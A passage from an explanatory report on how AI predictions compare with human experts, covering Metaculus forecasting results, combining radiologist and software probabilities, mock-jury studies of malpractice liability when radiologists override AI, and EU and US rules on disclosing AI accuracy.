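| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead was larger in spring 2025 than at the start of the period, so the results up to then didn't indicate that it would nearly disappear by the next comparison, in spring 2026. Metaculus reports a 95% confidence interval for the lead of 11.4 to 28.6 points in spring 2025 and −2.4 to 4.9 in spring 2026, a fall too large to be chance. The questions differ each season, so easier questions could account for part of the drop. But Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate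 benchmark, where the human forecasters have exceptional track records.

An overseer who averaged all six seasons would still expect the professionals to win by about 10 points per question. Halving the weight of each earlier season reduces that to 4.6 points, still far more than either 2026 result. Bates and Granger proposed both discounting old errors like this and using only the most recent ones. Wang and colleagues point out that weights based on fewer results are noisier and do worse if nothing has changed.

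Publication adds to the delay. The spring 2026 tournament ended in April, but its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), appeared on 2 September. Until then, the latest published comparison showed the 20-point lead from a year earlier. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, describes Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. That description doesn't fit either 2026 result. A stated accuracy rate should come with the model version and the date of the cases behind it, and an overseer should ask what has been released since.

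A team's record is also weak evidence of how accurate an individual member is. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The bot team did worse with more members. The top ten bots together lost to the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while all 274 together lost by 12.08. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which gives weak and strong bots equal weight. Equal weights are a good default for a few forecasters of similar skill, but not for everyone who offers a forecast.

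### From pooled forecasts to a clinical decision

A forecaster can move from 60% to 70% after seeing an AI's prediction and revise again next week, so there is no single point at which she either overrides the AI or doesn't. In medical screening, a patient either has further tests or doesn't, and the decision may be hard to reverse. Forecasts are also easier to score regularly. Metaculus scored 99 shared questions in its spring 2026 comparison within months, whereas screening programmes can take years to score.

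Hospitals could still pool probabilities before making the yes-or-no decision. Suppose a radiologist estimates a 1% risk of a bleed, the software estimates 8%, and the hospital treats patients whose risk is above 2%. An equal average of the log-odds gives 2.9%, so the hospital would treat the patient. But if the prevalence is 5% and the two estimates rest on independent evidence, the combined risk is 1.6%, which is below the treatment threshold.

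The right formula depends on how much the two opinions overlap. A forecaster can choose between the formulas by testing both on last season's results, and a hospital could do the same with past patients if it had kept both probabilities.

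## Mock-jury studies and disclosure rules

In the earlier examples, a missed bleed was 50 times as bad for the patient as a false alarm. The radiologist also faces a risk herself. If she dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to have a bleed, the patient may sue her, and the jury may learn that the software had found it. Her decision may depend on how she expects jurors to judge a doctor who overrode an AI, and on whether they would hear how often the AI is wrong.

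### How mock jurors judged a missed diagnosis

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. They had 1,334 US adults read a short description of a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The versions of each case differed only in what they said about an AI. Everyone answered a single question, which Xi and Shroff (2025) give in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" meant siding with the plaintiff (the patient or the patient's family).

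AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results for all the groups.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
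| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When people weren't told the AI's error rate, its result could hurt the radiologist's defence but did little to help it. In the bleed case, significantly more people sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). Slightly fewer did when the AI had also missed the bleed, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

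In the bleed case, disclosing the 50% false discovery rate cut the share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff over the radiologist by 24 points, to a level not significantly different from the result without AI. Disclosing the 1% false omission rate cut the share by 16 points.

In the cancer case, the reductions were only 6 and 7 points. With about 136 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The false discovery rate probably helped less in the cancer case than in the bleed case, since a gap of 18 points between the two effects would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the two conditions and their outcomes differed in severity.

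### Whether the error rates were a good defence

The 1% false omission rate is a good reason to excuse the radiologist. After an all-clear from that AI, the risk of a bleed is 1%, and it is lower if she also sees no bleed. That is below the 2% threshold from the earlier example, so she was right to accept the all-clear even though the patient did have a bleed.

The 50% false discovery rate is a much weaker excuse for dismissing the flag, although it had the larger effect. If a radiologist with 95% sensitivity and specificity reads the flagged scan as clear, and her errors are independent of the AI's, there is still a 5% chance that the flag was correct. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, she should not have dismissed it.

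The jurors' reaction makes more sense if they had overestimated the AI at first. Suppose they had assumed that 95% of its flags were right. The same radiologist's clear reading would then leave a 50% risk, and dismissing the flag would look reckless. Learning that half the flags are wrong lowers that risk to 5%, which should make people more lenient, even if they still don't excuse her. Bernstein favours this kind of explanation, and suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

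The assumed ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm may also be too high for this case. The team used the same bleed case in a later experiment, in which doctors gave the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse. A false alarm could deprive a stroke patient of that drug, which is worse than an unnecessary scan. If a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9%, and dismissing a flag with a 5% risk is the right decision.

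Jurors may not have responded to the size of the number. The researchers suggest that error rates may work by reminding people that AI is imperfect, much as a warning without a figure reduced over-reliance in the tissue-image experiments. They tested only one false discovery rate, so a useful follow-up would tell some jurors that only 5% of the AI's flags are wrong. That should hurt the radiologist's defence if jurors use the number, and help it if they only need the reminder.

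### How fear of blame changes the threshold

The verdicts give a rough idea of how much a radiologist's threshold might move. Suppose her own loss from a missed bleed is proportional to the chance that a juror sides against her, and that without AI she would use the patient's threshold of 2%. In the bleed case, a juror is 1.3 times as likely to side against her if the AI flagged the scan as if no AI was used, which lowers her threshold to 1.5%. She would then accept a flag on a scan with a 1.7% risk, which she would dismiss under the Bayesian rule. If she expected jurors to hear the 50% false discovery rate, her threshold would be about 2.3%, and she would dismiss the flag.

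This shift is fairly small. A larger one could come from the fact that false alarms mostly harm other people. In Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird describes biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI", and says patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, while everyone pays more for healthcare.

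If the radiologist feels only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm, her threshold for accepting a flag falls from a 2% chance of a bleed to 0.2%. The flags from the software in the first example are right 32% of the time. To dismiss one, she would need evidence about 240 times, rather than 24 times, as likely without a bleed as with one, so she would accept nearly every flag. Disclosing error rates to jurors would hardly help, because it makes a miss less damaging to her but doesn't make her feel any more of the harm of a false alarm. Doctors face this pressure without AI too, but software that flags many healthy patients gives them many more occasions to give in to it.

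Disclosure could also lead radiologists to accept all-clears they should question. When jurors knew the AI's 1% false omission rate, only 34% sided against a radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI. By the same calculation, that would raise her threshold for investigating a scan after an all-clear to 3.2%, so she might not investigate one with a 2.5% risk of a bleed, even though she should.

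Reading a scan twice, before and after seeing the AI's output, may give radiologists some protection against liability. In the team's 2026 experiment with 282 people, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7% sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist also read it beforehand. Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, but it also produces the record of initial readings that a hospital needs to measure its radiologists' accuracy without AI.

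### From a short description to a courtroom

The participants were laypeople who answered one question after reading a few paragraphs. Real jurors see far more evidence, usually including experts who disagree about what a competent radiologist would have done. A plaintiff's lawyer could also respond to the false discovery rate by citing a figure that makes the software look better. In the first example, 68% of the software's flags are wrong, but it catches 90% of bleeds. Nobody has tested what jurors do when they hear both figures.

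The participants also did not deliberate, which could make the effects larger or smaller. If each of twelve jurors independently favored the plaintiff at the rates in the bleed case, a majority would initially favor the plaintiff in 56% of juries without AI, 92% when the AI had found the bleed, and 36% when jurors also knew the 50% false discovery rate. If discussion mostly strengthens the initial majority, the effect on verdicts would be greater than the individual answers suggest. But one juror who understands the figures could change the others' minds.

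Most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State Health News, although lawyers' guesses about what a jury would decide presumably influence the settlements. The bleed and cancer cases also cover only missed diagnoses, so they can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed a patient by accepting an AI's false flag. Researchers could study that with the design used in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who either accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice before a patient came to harm.

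The most important gap is that neither of the team's experiments measured what doctors do. Radiologists in the hospital records dismissed many flags, so fear of a lawsuit evidently doesn't make them accept every one. It is still unknown whether they would dismiss more flags, or choose better ones to dismiss, if they knew that a jury would hear the AI's error rates.

### What EU law will require

A radiologist can use an error rate in her decision, or in her defence, only if someone has measured and disclosed it. The EU's AI Act will require some of this information for high-risk systems. This year's amendments did not change the Act's main requirements on accuracy and oversight. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current text.

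The Act doesn't list the accuracy metrics that providers must declare, so a provider could give sensitivity and specificity but leave out the predictive values. The duty to describe circumstances that may affect accuracy might not cover prevalence, because overall accuracy can stay the same when prevalence changes.

The Act guarantees little more than an overall accuracy rate. It requires disclosure of performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". It doesn't require a confidence score for each output, although the instructions must, "where applicable", help users interpret outputs.

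The provisions on oversight are broader. Overseers can override a system in any particular situation, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and the organisations that use it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. No matching provision covers under-reliance, even though radiologists in the X-ray and prostate-scan experiments gave the AI too little weight. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This resembles the tie-breaker procedure but is stricter, because one person's doubt can block the match.

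These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The later date applies to a scan-reading program that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

Some programs may never have to comply. The Act will cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Manufacturers update medical AI often (three times during the German screening study), so coverage will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The Commission can also limit duties under the Act where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

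### What US law is about to stop requiring

The US has a more detailed rule for predictive tools in health record software, but it is about to end. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, developers of federally certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for tools such as sepsis alerts. These include the population the tool is for, its known risks and limits, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Like the EU's provisions, the rule covers the tool as a whole and the patients it suits, and does not require developers to report confidence in individual outputs.

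The health department's technology office, ONC, published a final rule on 28 October 2026 that removes this requirement, along with the developers' duty to apply risk management to such tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December. In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued that clinicians rarely opened this information while treating patients, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

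The first of those arguments is true but not very persuasive, because overall rates are mainly useful outside bedside care. Most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that a hospital's purchasing and safety teams were the main readers.

The effect will vary by tool. The FDA reviews software like the bleed detector in the first example as a medical device, but its draft guidance on labels doesn't require manufacturers to publish predictive values or separate results for each patient group. Many tools inside health record software fall outside the FDA's device review. The nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal safeguard left for those tools, and hospitals will have to ask for performance information in their contracts.

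Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to keep records of their own overrides, and cites Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval as an example. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. The reversals don't show who was right. A hospital that wants to tell a jury how often its software's flags are wrong will also need follow-up data on some of the flags its radiologists dismissed.
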